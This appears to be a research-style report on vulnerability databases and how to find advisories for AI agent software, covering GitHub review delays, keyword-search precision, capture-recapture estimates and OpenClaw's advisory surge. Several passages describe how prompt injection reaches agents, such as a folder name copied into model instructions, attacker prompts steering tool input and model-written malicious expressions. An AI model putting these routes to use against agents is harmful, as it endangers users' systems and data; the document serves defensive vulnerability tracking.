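In August 2025, Segal and colleagues counted 23,563 reviewed advisories in GitHub's database, 8.2% of the total. By an often-quoted estimate, GitHub would need 95 years to review the other 265,041, which implies about 2,790 reviews a year. It would take 65 years at the 2025 rate of 4,101 reviews a year, and about 18 years at the pace of the first nine months of 2026.

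GitHub does not intend to review the other 265,041 advisories, although all of these answers assume it does. Reviewed advisories cover packages in a dozen supported ecosystems, such as npm, pip for Python and Maven for Java. The unreviewed ones all came from the NVD, which covers every kind of software. GitHub (2022) says it created the "unreviewed" category for advisories outside the supported ecosystems. In June 2022 it then imported the NVD's whole history, which brought the database to more than 160,000 advisories.

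GitHub calls the "unreviewed" label misleading because its curators have already looked at most of these advisories and found that they affect no supported package. The number of older vulnerabilities that GitHub reviewed fell from 2,093 in 2024 to 367 in 2025, which it says is because it is running out of them. This is GitHub's account of its own work, and it may have missed some relevant advisories. In 2025, for example, it ran campaigns to re-examine Go packages after an internal review found inconsistent coverage. But a few thousand overlooked advisories would be a much smaller problem than 265,041.

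An advisory may be "unreviewed" because nobody has checked it yet, because it concerns unsupported software, or because it doesn't describe a valid vulnerability. A collector that leaves out all unreviewed advisories therefore removes some noise, but also loses 23,129 that have a critical severity rating, compared with 3,391 critical ones among the reviewed. GitHub's scope includes agent libraries on npm or in Python's package index, but may not include a desktop agent or an MCP server that users copy straight from a repository. GitHub is also a CNA, and in 2025, for the first time, it published more CVEs for software outside the supported ecosystems (1,480) than inside them (1,423).

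### Two routes to a review

GitHub reviews repository advisories sooner than records that arrive through the NVD. For advisories published after June 2022, Segal and colleagues found a median wait of 0.45 days for repository advisories and 0.84 days for NVD records. GitHub reviewed 95.4% of the repository advisories within five days, but only 78.2% of the NVD records.

The gap is much wider when measured from the developer's release of a fix, with medians of 2 days and 28 days. Most of the extra time passes before the record reaches GitHub, so faster reviewers would barely reduce it. During the delay, an attacker can find the flaw by comparing the fixed code with the old code, while users have had no alert telling them to upgrade.

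Segal and colleagues modelled the average time from fix to review as a queue with an extra delay for records that go through the NVD first:

T = 1/(μ₁ − λ) + p/μ₂

Here λ is the number of advisories that arrive per day (3.413), and μ₁ is the number GitHub can review per day (3.433). A share p (0.474) of advisories goes through the NVD first, which adds an average delay of 1/μ₂, or about 167 days with μ₂ = 0.006. The first term comes to 50 days and the second to 79, for a total of 129. If only 10% of advisories went through the NVD first, the second term would fall to about 17 days and the total to 67.

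This suggests that maintainers could nearly halve the average delay by publishing their own advisories, but the projects that already do so are also better run in other ways. Among projects with a known score, 69.3% of those that publish their own advisories have a written security policy, compared with 39.5% of the others. A neglected project wouldn't necessarily release a fix and an advisory together just because it started publishing its own advisories.

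The first term also shows that the model has little spare capacity. If arrivals grew by 0.6%, λ would equal μ₁ and the queue would grow without limit. This isn't a forecast, because Segal and colleagues chose μ₁ to match the observed waits and didn't measure how much work GitHub's staff could handle. But arrivals in 2026 rose by far more than 0.6%.

### The surge of 2026

In GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026), Madison Ficorilli, the head of the curation team, reports that new repository advisories rose from about 650 a week to more than 5,000 between January and May. In May, GitHub received almost 4,000 requests for CVE numbers, nearly ten times as many as a year before. It published 1,560 reviewed advisories that month, more than five times its usual output, but still fell behind. GitHub has missed its internal targets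 since mid-April, when NIST cut back enrichment, so a team that switched from the NVD to GitHub that month would have faced a growing backlog there too.

Each advisory also takes more work than it used to. A curator can finish in a few minutes when a report names the package, the affected versions and the fix, but more reports now leave some of this out. The curator may then have to find out whether "foo" means the npm package or an unrelated Java one, or search old releases to see when a bug first appeared. GitHub decided not to skip these checks, because scanners would pass any mistake on to users as a false alarm.

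*Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 23 September, GitHub's advisory database contained 10,492 reviewed advisories published in 2026, compared with 3,376 to 3,693 a year from 2023 to 2025. GitHub's figure for 2025 is higher, at 4,101, because it includes older vulnerabilities reviewed that year. No single project explains the increase in 2026. The largest contributor, the agent project OpenClaw, accounts for 629 advisories, or 6%.

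The study's main subject is security fixes that developers made with AI coding tools. To see whether GitHub reviews these faster, Segal and colleagues compared them with other advisories from the same months, weighted so that 2026 counts for 92%, and with advisories from July 2022 to August 2025. They found no clear difference in average delay between the AI-assisted fixes and the others from the same months. The two comparison groups, however, show how much the wait has changed for everyone:

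| Wait before review | July 2022 to August 2025 | Mostly 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Repository advisories, mean | 23.8 days | 19.7 days |
| Repository advisories, median | 0.45 days | 6.0 days |
| Repository advisories reviewed within a day | 69.9% | 21.2% |
| NVD records, mean | 44.3 days | 18.6 days |
| NVD records, median | 1.1 days | 7.4 days |
| NVD records reviewed within a day | 47.5% | 19.8% |

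The means fell although the typical advisory waited much longer. A few very old records, one of which waited 2,319 days, had raised the earlier means. If every wait is capped at 91.9 days, the overall mean rises from about 8 days in the earlier period to about 18 in the later one. The 2026 figures leave out advisories still waiting on 23 September, so the final averages will probably be higher.

The share of advisories on the faster route rose from 44.3% to 80.1%, which is close to the change recommended based on the queue model. This increase didn't shorten the typical wait, because the recommendation depended on the number of arrivals staying the same.

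The two studies' waiting times are comparable for repository advisories but not for NVD records. Both count the wait for a repository advisory from the day the maintainer publishes it, and both find a median of 0.45 days for the years after mid-2022. For NVD records, the earlier study counts from when the record appears in GitHub's database, and the later one from when it appears in the NVD. If the mcp-remote advisory counts as an NVD record, it waited 2 hours and 38 minutes by the first definition and 4 hours and 53 minutes by the second. The queue model's 129 days are counted from an even earlier point, the release of the fix, so comparing that figure with the 19-day averages of 2026 would suggest an improvement that never happened.

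The later study also found a delay before repository advisories enter GitHub's central database, which normally happens only after GitHub reviews them. The median wait after the maintainer published an advisory was 0.4 days for those that entered in January 2026 and 41.4 days for those that entered in September. The advisories were already public on the projects' own pages during that time, so a company that depends on a few agent tools can check those pages directly and learn about a flaw more than a month earlier.

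### NIST's plans for automation

On 12 August 2026 NIST asked the public how it should modernise the NVD. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the request contained 30 questions and allowed replies until 13 October. NIST wrote that periodic scans, fixed priorities and manual repairs were becoming inadequate, and that it wanted a "continuous, contextual, and automated" system. According to *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era*, a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026), NIST also asked whether the present identifiers, product names and severity scores are good enough. If NIST replaced any of these, collectors would need new code to read the data.

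NIST started building before it had the answers. Its *Shaping the NVD for the Future* announced a revision of the CPE standard and V-etalon, a tool that uses AI to help enrich records. NIST's *The Development of an AI Agent Enrichment Workflow* (2026) invited people to a webinar on 17 September about the approach, the problems encountered and early results from the NVD. Product names are a sensible place to use such a tool, because they take up most of the analysts' time and a person can check a suggested name against a dictionary. Severity scores are harder to automate, because it isn't clear what the tool should match. When the Office of Inspector General repeated its scoring test with an AI model, the results were about as inconsistent as those of its specialists.

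Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek replied on behalf of the Institute for Security and Technology and the Software Safety Institute with *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*. They argued that AI-driven threats are outpacing traditional vulnerability management and proposed four structural changes to the whole CVE system. These changes go beyond faster enrichment, since much of the work at NIST and GitHub is repairing records that arrived incomplete. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra, whom Poireault interviewed about the request, thought AI was useful for finding flaws but would not yet trust it to repair critical systems without a person checking.

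### One central source or many

The case for central enrichment is strongest for product names, because automatic matching works only if every record uses the same name for the same product. If NIST doesn't supply the names, thousands of users have to do the same work separately or pay a company for it. NIST told the Office of Inspector General that about 300,000 users had downloaded NVD data in one month. A public body also has less reason than a vendor to play down a flaw, although NIST gave the office no evidence that vendors' scores are biased.

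The best argument for using many sources is that one lapsed contract nearly stopped enrichment for everybody in 2024. The watchdog surveyed cybersecurity professionals who had signed an open letter complaining about the NVD. Three quarters said they now relied on it less, but 80% agreed that it provides data they can't get elsewhere, which is more surprising given that they had already complained. Supporters of many sources also argue that a vendor knows its own product best and may have information that outside analysts can't see. According to daily.dev's summary, the Socket article reports a consensus that relying on a single central source is no longer viable. Socket sells security tools, so it stands to gain if that is true.

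Having many sources helps less if they copy from each other. GitHub took 67% of its reviewed advisories, and all of its unreviewed ones, from the NVD. When two databases agree, both may be repeating one CNA's mistake or one invented vulnerability. CISA and NIST enriched records separately, but they coordinated little and used the same contractor. The watchdog counted at least 21,000 cases of duplicated work, which cost NIST about $200,000.

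The US government has also promised an AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Geller (2026) reported that experts found the promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first.

The better arrangement probably depends on the field. Severity is partly a matter of judgment, so a collector should keep every available score and note who gave it. Product names need one shared system, even if vendors fill in most entries and NIST only checks them. At present, a desktop agent outside NIST's three groups and GitHub's supported package registries gets neither service. Its CVE record will contain whatever the CNA wrote, and if the CNA left out a severity score or listed the wrong affected versions, neither NIST nor GitHub is scheduled to correct it.

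## Finding agent-related records by keyword in GitHub advisories

Even a complete, reviewed advisory has no field indicating whether the software is an AI agent or uses a language model, so a program that collects only agent-related records has to infer this from the text. MCPThreatHive uses a language model to score each item for relevance. Searching for words such as "llm" (large language model) or "mcp" takes less computation and gives the same result every time.

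### What an advisory leaves out

GCVE's *GHSA-793V-GXFP-9Q9H* (2025) reproduces the whole GitHub advisory for a flaw in spacy-llm, a Python package for analysing text with language models. The record gives the package's name and registry, the affected and fixed versions, a CVE alias, two weakness types, the severity, a one-sentence description and six links. A person can guess from the name that the package involves a language model, but a program can only match the letters "llm", and it would have no such clue if the package were called "mailhelper".

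Weakness types help a little. CWE-1427 covers prompt injection, and GCVE's *CWE-1427* lists the GitLab flaw CVE-2024-3303 under it. But many flaws in agents don't involve prompt injection, and few records have this number. In November 2026, vuln.today's *CWE-1427*, a page on a site that combines several databases, listed only 17 CVEs. One of them was a flaw in Johnson Controls software that let an attacker load a malicious file in place of the real one. The usual number for that flaw is CWE-427, so 1427 may be a typo. Another type, CWE-1426, covers software that fails to check a model's output, but in *CWE-1426* MITRE tells people not to use it for real vulnerabilities.

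The GCVE standard *BCP-05-X-01* (June 2026) adds labels about AI to vulnerability records. These labels show that somebody used AI to write or analyse the record, so they don't indicate whether the flaw is in an agent or, for example, a printer.

### The keyword search and its precision

Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, searched GitHub advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026. They looked for five groups of keywords in the descriptions and other fields:

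- general terms, such as "llm", "gpt" and "embeddings"
- companies and models, such as "openai", "anthropic", "claude", "llama" and "mistral"
- frameworks and tools for running models or building agents, such as "langchain", "flowise", "ollama" and "vllm"
- protocol terms, such as "mcp" and "model context protocol"
- databases that store text for models to search, such as "chroma" and "milvus"

Of the 295 advisories the search found, 162 concerned packages from PyPI, the main registry for Python code, and 96 concerned packages from npm. The counts for all six registries add up to 296, perhaps because one advisory affected packages in two of them.

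A keyword match doesn't prove that the software uses a language model, so Shifat and colleagues looked up all 133 affected packages and sorted them by hand. They classed a package as related if it would lose its main purpose without its language-model features, and as possibly related if it would still work without them but often serves as part of a language-model system. One author did the sorting, a second checked it, and they settled disagreements by discussion.

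| Group | Packages | Advisories | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 84 | 226 | vLLM, Ollama, LangChain |
| Possibly related | 16 | 34 | Keras, Milvus, n8n |
| Unrelated | 33 | 35 | Wasmtime, Directus |

If only advisories in the related group count as correct, precision is 226/295, or 77%. If the possibly related group counts too, it is 260/295, or 88%. That is good for such a simple filter, but precision measured by package is only 63% under the strict reading and 75% under the loose one. It is lower because related packages had 2.7 advisories each on average, while unrelated ones had barely more than one. A team that used the search to choose packages to watch would find a quarter of them irrelevant, even under the loose reading.

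Precision would probably be even lower for a collector that covers only agents, because many people use vLLM, a program for running language models, without building an agent.

Shifat and colleagues also judged packages rather than individual flaws. A bug in the login page of an agent framework counts as agent-related because the framework is. GitLab would count as unrelated because it works without a language model, even though attackers exploit one of its flaws, CVE-2024-3303, through prompt injection.

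### Advisories that match no keyword

Shifat and colleagues can't tell how many relevant advisories their search missed, because they sorted only the packages it found. That is enough to calculate precision but not recall. They acknowledge that some relevant advisories may not mention any language-model terms. A keyword list also goes out of date as new projects appear and old ones change their names.

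One alternative is to choose the projects first and then collect all their advisories, whatever words they contain. In *Security in the Wild*, Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu picked 89 popular applications built around language models and three programs for running models. By June 2025 these projects had published 50 advisories on GitHub. This method would find the login bug even if its advisory never mentioned AI. But the applications all had more than 1,000 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks), so this selection would miss small projects, including many MCP servers. All 21 application advisories came from ten of the applications. The other 79 had published none, and the data can't show whether they had any known flaws.

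### Estimating the total from two collections

Comparing two incomplete collections can give an estimate of how much both have missed. Biologists count fish this way. They catch some, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish.

Here is an invented example with advisories. Suppose that GitHub has published 160 advisories about agents, though nobody knows this number. Collection A comes from a keyword search and contains 120 of them. Collection B comes from a hand-picked list of projects and contains 80, of which 60 are also in A. Since A has 60 of the 80 advisories in B, or 75%, it probably has about 75% of all of them. The total is then 120/0.75, or 160. The usual formula gives the same answer:

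total ≈ (size of A × size of B) / overlap = (120 × 80) / 60 = 160

Together the two collections contain 140 different advisories, so about 20 are in neither. The recall of the keyword search is 120/160, or 75%.

*Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) calls this the Lincoln-Petersen estimator and mentions other uses, such as estimating the number of faults in a large program or the number of papers on a subject. *Fishing for phishes* (2007) applied the method to two major collections of phishing-site reports to estimate how much phishing there was on the internet.

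The calculation works only if advisories in A are neither more nor less likely than others to be in B, which is often not true of real collections. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues searched GitHub for candidate projects using terms such as "llm" and "openai". Projects tagged with those words are also more likely to use them in their advisories, so the collection would overlap too much with the results of a keyword search and make the search look more complete than it is.

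### Why copying makes the estimate too low

Copying between databases breaks the rule more badly. In the example, suppose that whoever maintains B imports records from A. Nobody has found anything new, and the two collections still contain 140 different advisories between them. The estimate changes anyway:

| | B copies nothing | B copies 40 records from A | B copies everything in A |
|---|---|---|---|
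| Size of A | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Size of B | 80 | 120 | 140 |
| Overlap | 60 | 100 | 120 |
| Estimated total | 160 | 144 | 140 |
| Estimated number missing from both | 20 | 4 | 0 |

If B copies everything, the formula gives a total of exactly 140, so nothing seems to be missing even though 20 advisories still are. *Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) describes the same problem in health statistics, where a clinic or court may refer people from one list to another. The paper compares this to netting some fish, setting a few aside and counting them again in the second catch.

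Vulnerability databases share records. GitHub imports them from the NVD and from databases for Python, Rust, Go and other languages. OSV's *Data sources* lists GitHub's database and the Python one among OSV's inputs. According to *Never Emitted* (2026), most downstream databases mirror GitHub's bulk export, and most scanners use the NVD's copy of CVE records. Gomez-Rangel and colleagues also searched the NVD with their keywords and found mostly vulnerabilities they already had. Because GitHub and the NVD share records, this overlap is little help in judging what both lack.

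Adding a third list doesn't necessarily help. Jones and colleagues looked at English data on problem drug users from treatment, arrest and probation records, which together contained 192,551 people. Four statistical models with different assumptions about how the lists depended on one another all fitted these data perfectly, but their estimates of the total number of users ranged from 288,000 to 927,000.

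Failed matches have the opposite effect. In ecology, as *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) explains, an error in reading an animal's DNA creates a "ghost" that nobody catches again, so the estimate is too high. An advisory with two identifiers can raise the estimate in the same way. OSV's *Vulnerability Database* lists the spacy-llm flaw as GHSA-793v-gxfp-9q9h, from March 2025, and again as PYSEC-2026-1934, from July 2026. If A stores one identifier, B stores the other and the program doesn't treat them as aliases, it will count two flaws and no overlap. If this happened to ten of the 60 shared advisories in the example, the estimate would rise from 160 to 192.

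These errors are not visible in the result. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used overlapping logs to estimate how many of an AI agent's actions were missing from all of them. The true number was known, and each estimate came with a range that should have contained it 95% of the time. When Theodoro matched log entries by exact identifiers, the ranges contained the true number about 95% of the time in both test environments. Matching entries by what the action did lowered this to 89% in one environment and 40% in the other.

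It would be safer to measure a keyword search's recall by reading a random sample of the advisories it rejected. Suppose it rejected 4,000, roughly a year's worth at the 2025 rate, and a team reads 400 of them and finds four about language-model software. That suggests the search missed about 40 in all. With the 260 that Shifat and colleagues found under the loose reading, recall would be 260/300, or 87%. But four in 400 is compatible with anything from about 10 to 100 missed advisories, which would put recall between 72% and 96%. The method doesn't need a second database, and the team could classify most advisories in seconds from the package's name. It still can't count flaws that have no GitHub advisory.

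### The model's part in an attack

Shifat and colleagues also examined whether their 295 advisories show what is distinctive about attacks on language-model software. The advisories covered 99 weakness types. The most common was code injection (CWE-94), with 24 advisories, followed by command injection (CWE-77) and the unsafe loading of stored data (CWE-502), with 22 each. All three are familiar from ordinary software, and the study found no new kind of coding mistake specific to language models. This is partly because MITRE, which maintains the CWE list, discourages use of the CWE number for unchecked model output.

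A weakness type describes the mistake in the code but not how an attacker reaches it. Shifat and colleagues illustrate this with spacy-llm, a package that builds its prompts from a template, which is text with gaps for the program to fill in. An attacker who can supply the template can include code that spacy-llm will run. The advisory lists CWE-94 and CWE-1336, which covers template mistakes, but neither type indicates that the template was for a prompt.

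The spacy-llm template injection isn't an ideal example, because the model plays no part in the attack. Snyk's *Template Injection Affecting spacy-llm package* (2025) shows the planted code running while the package is still assembling the prompt, so the model's answer can't change the result. A better example from the study is GHSA-3ch2-jxxc-v4xf, in which an attacker's prompt influences the input the model passes to a tool, and the software then executes that input.

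To describe such routes, two authors independently labelled 100 advisories drawn at random from the 260 related and possibly related ones. They used OWASP's list of ten risks for language-model applications and could give an advisory more than one label.

| OWASP category | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply Chain | 44 |
| Excessive Agency | 20 |
| Prompt Injection | 18 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 17 |
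| Unbounded Consumption | 17 |
| Improper Output Handling | 12 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 1 |

The other two categories, System Prompt Leakage and Misinformation, didn't appear. Supply Chain covers risks from compromised models, data, tools or dependencies. Almost any flaw in a package that other developers build on could fit this category, so its high count may reflect the makeup of GitHub's database, which consists of such packages, more than how people attack agents.

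Combinations of labels are more informative. Thirty-seven advisories had more than one label, and seven combined Prompt Injection, Improper Output Handling and Excessive Agency. In these seven, an attacker influences the model, the software doesn't check the model's output, and the model has permission to do damage. The weakness type may be plain command injection, which would be the same if the attacker had typed the command into a web form.

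The two annotators' labels agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 and a Gwet's AC1 of 0.95. Both measures equal 1 for perfect agreement and correct for the agreement expected by chance, but they calculate chance agreement differently. If both annotators gave a label to eight of 100 advisories, neither gave it to 88, and each alone gave it to two more, they would agree on 96% of the advisories. Kappa would be 0.78 and AC1 would be 0.95, close to the study's figures, but the annotators would agree on only eight of the 12 advisories that at least one of them gave the label. Kappa is therefore the better guide to how reliable the rarer labels are.

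### How LiLCVE chose its vulnerabilities

In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) studied a narrower group of vulnerabilities, those an attacker can exploit only if the model does something. The model might write the harmful code, choose a tool for the attacker, or produce text that another part of the program handles unsafely. Their dataset, LiLCVE, contains 41 such vulnerabilities.

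Ma and colleagues started with the names of 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a site that pays people for finding flaws in AI and machine-learning software. They searched for these names only in the affected-product fields, to exclude records that merely mentioned a component in the description. This search returned 1,489 records from GitHub, 550 from the NVD and 1,751 from OSV. They then merged records that shared an alias or linked to the same fix, and checked the remaining doubtful ones by hand. Almost a quarter of the records were duplicates, which left 2,888 vulnerabilities.

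Five security researchers then labelled every vulnerability. They judged 2,772 unrelated to language models and kept 116. Of these, 41 required the model for the attack, and the other 75 were flaws in language-model software that could be attacked without it. By their labels, the name search had a precision of 4% for vulnerabilities related to language models and 1.4% for those whose attack needs the model.

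These figures are much lower than 77%, but they aren't directly comparable because Shifat and colleagues accepted every advisory for a related package, while Ma and colleagues judged each flaw separately and left it out of the 41 if the evidence was insufficient. Huntr's list also covers machine learning in general. Even so, 116 is surprisingly few for 2023 to 2025, given that Shifat and colleagues found 226 advisories for related packages in 13 months. LiLCVE is useful as a set of carefully checked examples, but not as a count of all such flaws.

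One of the 41 is CVE-2025-46725, a flaw in Langroid, a framework for building agents. An attacker gets the agent to write a malicious expression into a query, and the program evaluates it. A collector that sorted by weakness type would group this flaw with the spacy-llm one because both are code injection, even though here the model writes the harmful code.

Shifat and colleagues plan to develop software that detects a model's involvement from the text of an advisory, and to check it against their 100 labelled examples. Ma and colleagues doubt that existing records contain enough information for this. Besides the records, their reviewers had to read demonstrations of the attacks, developers' discussions and the code of the fixes, so a collector would have to fetch those too.

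## OpenClaw: hundreds of advisories under several identifiers

Every OpenClaw advisory concerns an AI agent because the whole project is one, but counting the project's flaws is harder. In February and March 2026, OpenClaw's maintainers published advisories so fast that most had no CVE. When CVEs followed, some flaws also got a second GitHub advisory.

### From launch to 629 advisories

OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer, takes instructions through chat services such as Slack, Telegram and Discord, and carries them out by running commands and using other programs. Its author, Peter Steinberger, first called it Clawdbot and then Moltbot. *ClawdPwned*, a study of OpenClaw's skills, reports that OpenClaw has more than 141,000 GitHub stars. Gooding (2026) reports in *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* that it became the most-starred repository on GitHub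 within weeks of its launch.

About three weeks after OpenClaw went viral, the project had published more than 200 advisories, or around ten a day. Its security page listed 255 by 10 March. Segal and colleagues counted 629 reviewed advisories for OpenClaw as of 23 September. The machine-learning library TensorFlow came second with 421.

An agent that takes orders from chat messages needs many checks on who may give which orders, and researchers had suddenly started testing all of them, so these numbers don't prove that OpenClaw is unusually badly written. Most of the advisories describe a way around one of these checks. In one case, OpenClaw recognised approved Telegram users by their usernames, which people can change. In another, it copied the name of the current folder into the model's instructions, so an attacker who controlled that name could add their own instructions.

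Some advisories hardly matter to ordinary users. CVE-2026-26323 has a severity score of 8.6, but the flaw is in a script that only the project's contributors run, and the installed program doesn't include it. A collector that sorts by severity would put this flaw above dozens that affect everybody.

### A request for 170 CVEs

The security company VulnCheck, which is also a CNA, noticed that 170 of the advisories had no CVE. Several customers had asked about them, and VulnCheck wanted the flaws to have CVEs before attackers started exploiting them. It contacted two OpenClaw maintainers. One didn't answer, and the other wrote, "GHSA's are fine at this stage, thanks."

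In a working group of the CVE Project, VulnCheck then called "dibs" on all 170. Dibs is an informal signal to other CNAs that an organisation intends to examine a vulnerability and may assign a CVE, so that they don't duplicate the work. MITRE, which oversees many of the CNAs, refused the request. It argued that dibs applies to a particular vulnerability that meets the programme's criteria, and that a CNA can't use it to mark a whole supplier as "hot". VulnCheck accepted that a mass request was probably the wrong format.

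Looking at the advisories one at a time can prevent duplicate CVEs. For example, GHSA-8j9w-9pm5-pv8m, which has no CVE, has a title that begins "DUPLICATE of GHSA-3c6h-g97w-fg78". If VulnCheck had given every advisory a CVE without checking, that flaw would have ended up with two. Josh Bressers of the security company Anchore, however, thought MITRE was being pedantic when somebody had offered to do the work.

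VulnCheck still assigned CVEs individually after the refusal. On 5 March alone, 46 CVEs for OpenClaw appeared, and records at GCVE (2026) list VulnCheck as the assigner of at least three of them. Other CNAs assigned some too. GCVE's *OpenClaw Canvas Path Traversal Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists a CVE assigned by the Zero Day Initiative, CVE-2026-3689. The same flaw also has the Zero Day Initiative's own identifier, ZDI-26-227, and a third, GHSA-jq4x-98m3-ggq6.

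### Whether a flaw still needs a CVE

The argument for CVEs is mainly about the security tools companies already have. Gooding points out that most of their scanners, patch management systems and compliance tools look for CVE numbers, so these tools may miss a flaw that has only a GitHub advisory. Bressers said that mature security teams regularly use other identifiers, but that many groups "disregard anything that isn't a CVE".

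Alexandre Dulaunoy of CIRCL asked why anybody needs a CVE for a flaw that GitHub has already documented publicly. He would treat all sources as equally important and give up on one central list. Leonardo Lanzi, who heads the Italian response team GARR-CERT, agreed, because a central list is a single point of failure. A GitHub advisory is also much less work for maintainers, because they can publish it themselves, whereas a CVE requires a CNA, properly formatted data and a wait.

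A flaw from late March partly supports both sides. When a user set up OpenClaw to connect to a gateway (an OpenClaw server) on another machine, the program looked for gateways on the network and saved the address it found without asking for confirmation. An attacker on the same network could advertise a false gateway and collect the user's credentials. GitHub published a reviewed advisory on 31 March, with the package name, the affected versions and the fix. The CVE came 23 days later, a delay that Dulaunoy's approach would avoid.

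The official CVE record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-41342* (2026), contains a CPE, which the GitHub advisory lacks. VulnCheck supplied the CPE, so a company that matches its software by CPE could find the flaw even if NIST never enriched the record.

Dulaunoy's proposal also leaves more work for whoever combines the sources, because if all sources count equally, they have to notice when two describe the same flaw. GitHub at first failed to do this for the gateway flaw.

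### How one flaw got two GitHub advisories

GitHub's database has two advisories for the gateway flaw, GHSA-3cw3-5vxw-g2h3 and GHSA-gv2f-q4wp-fvh5. The time stamps in GCVE's *GHSA-3CW3-5VXW-G2H3* (2026), the CVE record and GitLab's *GHSA-gv2f-q4wp-fvh5* (2026) make the order clear:

| Date (2026, times in UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 March, 23:51 | GitHub publishes GHSA-3cw3, already reviewed |
| 20 April, 14:05 | VulnCheck reserves CVE-2026-41342 |
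| 23 April, 21:58 | VulnCheck publishes the CVE record, which cites GHSA-3cw3 |
| 24 April | GHSA-gv2f appears |
| 6 May | GHSA-gv2f changes, probably when GitHub withdraws it |
| 8 May, 18:13 | GHSA-3cw3 changes, probably when GitHub adds the CVE as an alias |

GHSA-3cw3 therefore came first, and GHSA-gv2f is almost certainly an automatic copy of the CVE record. GHSA-gv2f's original description matches the CVE's word for word, and it has the same weakness type, CWE-346 (failure to check where data came from), while GHSA-3cw3 has two others, CWE-287 and CWE-862. GitHub creates such copies when it automatically imports the NVD's feed.

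The import presumably looked for an advisory that already had the number CVE-2026-41342. GHSA-3cw3 couldn't have had it, since VulnCheck reserved the number almost three weeks after GitHub published the advisory. Finding no match, the import created a new one. It could have avoided this by checking the CVE record's references, the first of which links to GHSA-3cw3.

Other OpenClaw flaws also received duplicate advisories, which GitHub usually withdrew faster than GHSA-gv2f, which seems to have lasted 12 days. GitHub withdrew one within about two hours (OSV, *GHSA-x49q-fhhm-r9jf*, 2026), another after 20 hours (OSV, *GHSA-r2c6-8jc8-g32w*, 2026), and a third after three and a half days (OSV, *GHSA-8mr2-f9wf-hcfq*, 2026). A collector that checks GitHub every hour would have stored all four as new flaws, and would have to recheck old records to learn of the withdrawals.

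Withdrawing an advisory doesn't remove every copy either. On 14 May, GitLab's page for GHSA-gv2f showed the withdrawal notice but still listed all versions before 2026.3.28 as affected. A scanner that read only the version field would have reported the gateway flaw twice. GitLab's page for a different withdrawn duplicate, *GHSA-m8wm-r5vq-qjpg* (2026), shows the notice in place of the affected versions, which is safer.

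GitLab also appears to have moved its entry for the original. GitLab's *GHSA-3cw3-5vxw-g2h3* (2026), generated on 12 May, doesn't mention a CVE number. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41342* (2026), generated on 7 June, has the same title, date and text under the CVE number. A collector that used GitLab's page names as identifiers could have counted three flaws by June.

The total of 629 may include duplicates. Segal and colleagues downloaded every reviewed advisory, and OSV's records show that GitHub keeps at least two of the withdrawn duplicates in its folder of reviewed advisories. If GitHub's interface included withdrawn advisories in the download, the total counts some flaws twice.

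### Jerry Gamblin's tracker

Jerry Gamblin, a security engineer and the founder of RogoLabs, used OpenClaw to build the *OpenClaw CVE & Security Advisory Tracker* (2026). Every hour, the tracker reads GitHub's central advisory database, the security page of the OpenClaw repository and the CVE Project's repository of published records. It matches the GitHub advisories with CVEs and shows whether each CVE is published or only reserved. For reserved numbers, it also uses a CVE Project interface that reports their status.

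The repository's security page lists many advisories before GitHub's central database does, because of GitHub's review delays. On 11 March, the tracker listed 45 advisories from that page that the database didn't yet contain, 12 of them high-severity. The oldest dated from 23 February, more than two weeks earlier.

The tracker's tables contain 81 published CVEs on that date, compared with the 255 advisories on the project's page a day earlier. So roughly a third of the advisories had one. (A heading on the tracker puts the number of published CVEs at 11, apparently because the program hadn't updated it.)

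Gamblin added the fixed version for each flaw after researchers pointed out that readers might mistake the number of advisories for the number of unpatched flaws. Of the 81 CVEs, 42 list a fixed version in their titles, and none of these versions is later than 2026.2.23. Anybody who had installed that version or a newer one was safe from all 42.

The project's earlier names cause a different problem. The tracker tells users to search for "openclaw", "clawdbot", "moltbot" and "clawhub" (OpenClaw's skill marketplace), as well as two package addresses on npm. It also has a table of the names in each CVE record, which shows how much depends on the field a collector searches:

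| Search | CVEs found, out of 81 |
|---|---|
| "OpenClaw" in the description | 81 |
| "openclaw" as the exact product name, ignoring capitals | 74 |
| The npm package address for openclaw | 45 |

Four CVEs list the product as "clawdbot", and three list the name of a plugin, such as "voice-call". Searching by package address finds fewer of the CVEs because 33 records have no address, two have a plugin's address, and one has the address of the old clawdbot package. Searching the descriptions works best here, but Gamblin's program found these CVEs by the project's names, so the table can't show what such a search misses.

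Renaming can also cause scanners to miss users' vulnerable installations. Someone who installed the clawdbot package in January and never updated it has a very old version of OpenClaw. A scanner that looks for exact package names won't match an advisory filed under "openclaw" to that installation, even though the old version probably has the flaw.

### ClawSec, which started from the NVD

ClawSec is a set of skills for OpenClaw and similar agents, made by Prompt Security, a SentinelOne company. One of the skills supplies a list of security advisories meant for agents to read. An agent can compare this list with its installed skills and warn its user. The original repository, prompt-security/clawsec on GitHub, dates from 5 February 2026, according to the project index Ecosyste.ms.

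The early April version of ClawSec searched the NVD daily at 06:00 UTC. Its keywords included all three of OpenClaw's names and terms for prompt injection and another agent, NanoClaw. Users could also report threats as GitHub issues. When a maintainer approved a report, ClawSec published it under its own identifier, such as CLAW-2026-0042. This let the list include malicious skills, which seldom get a CVE.

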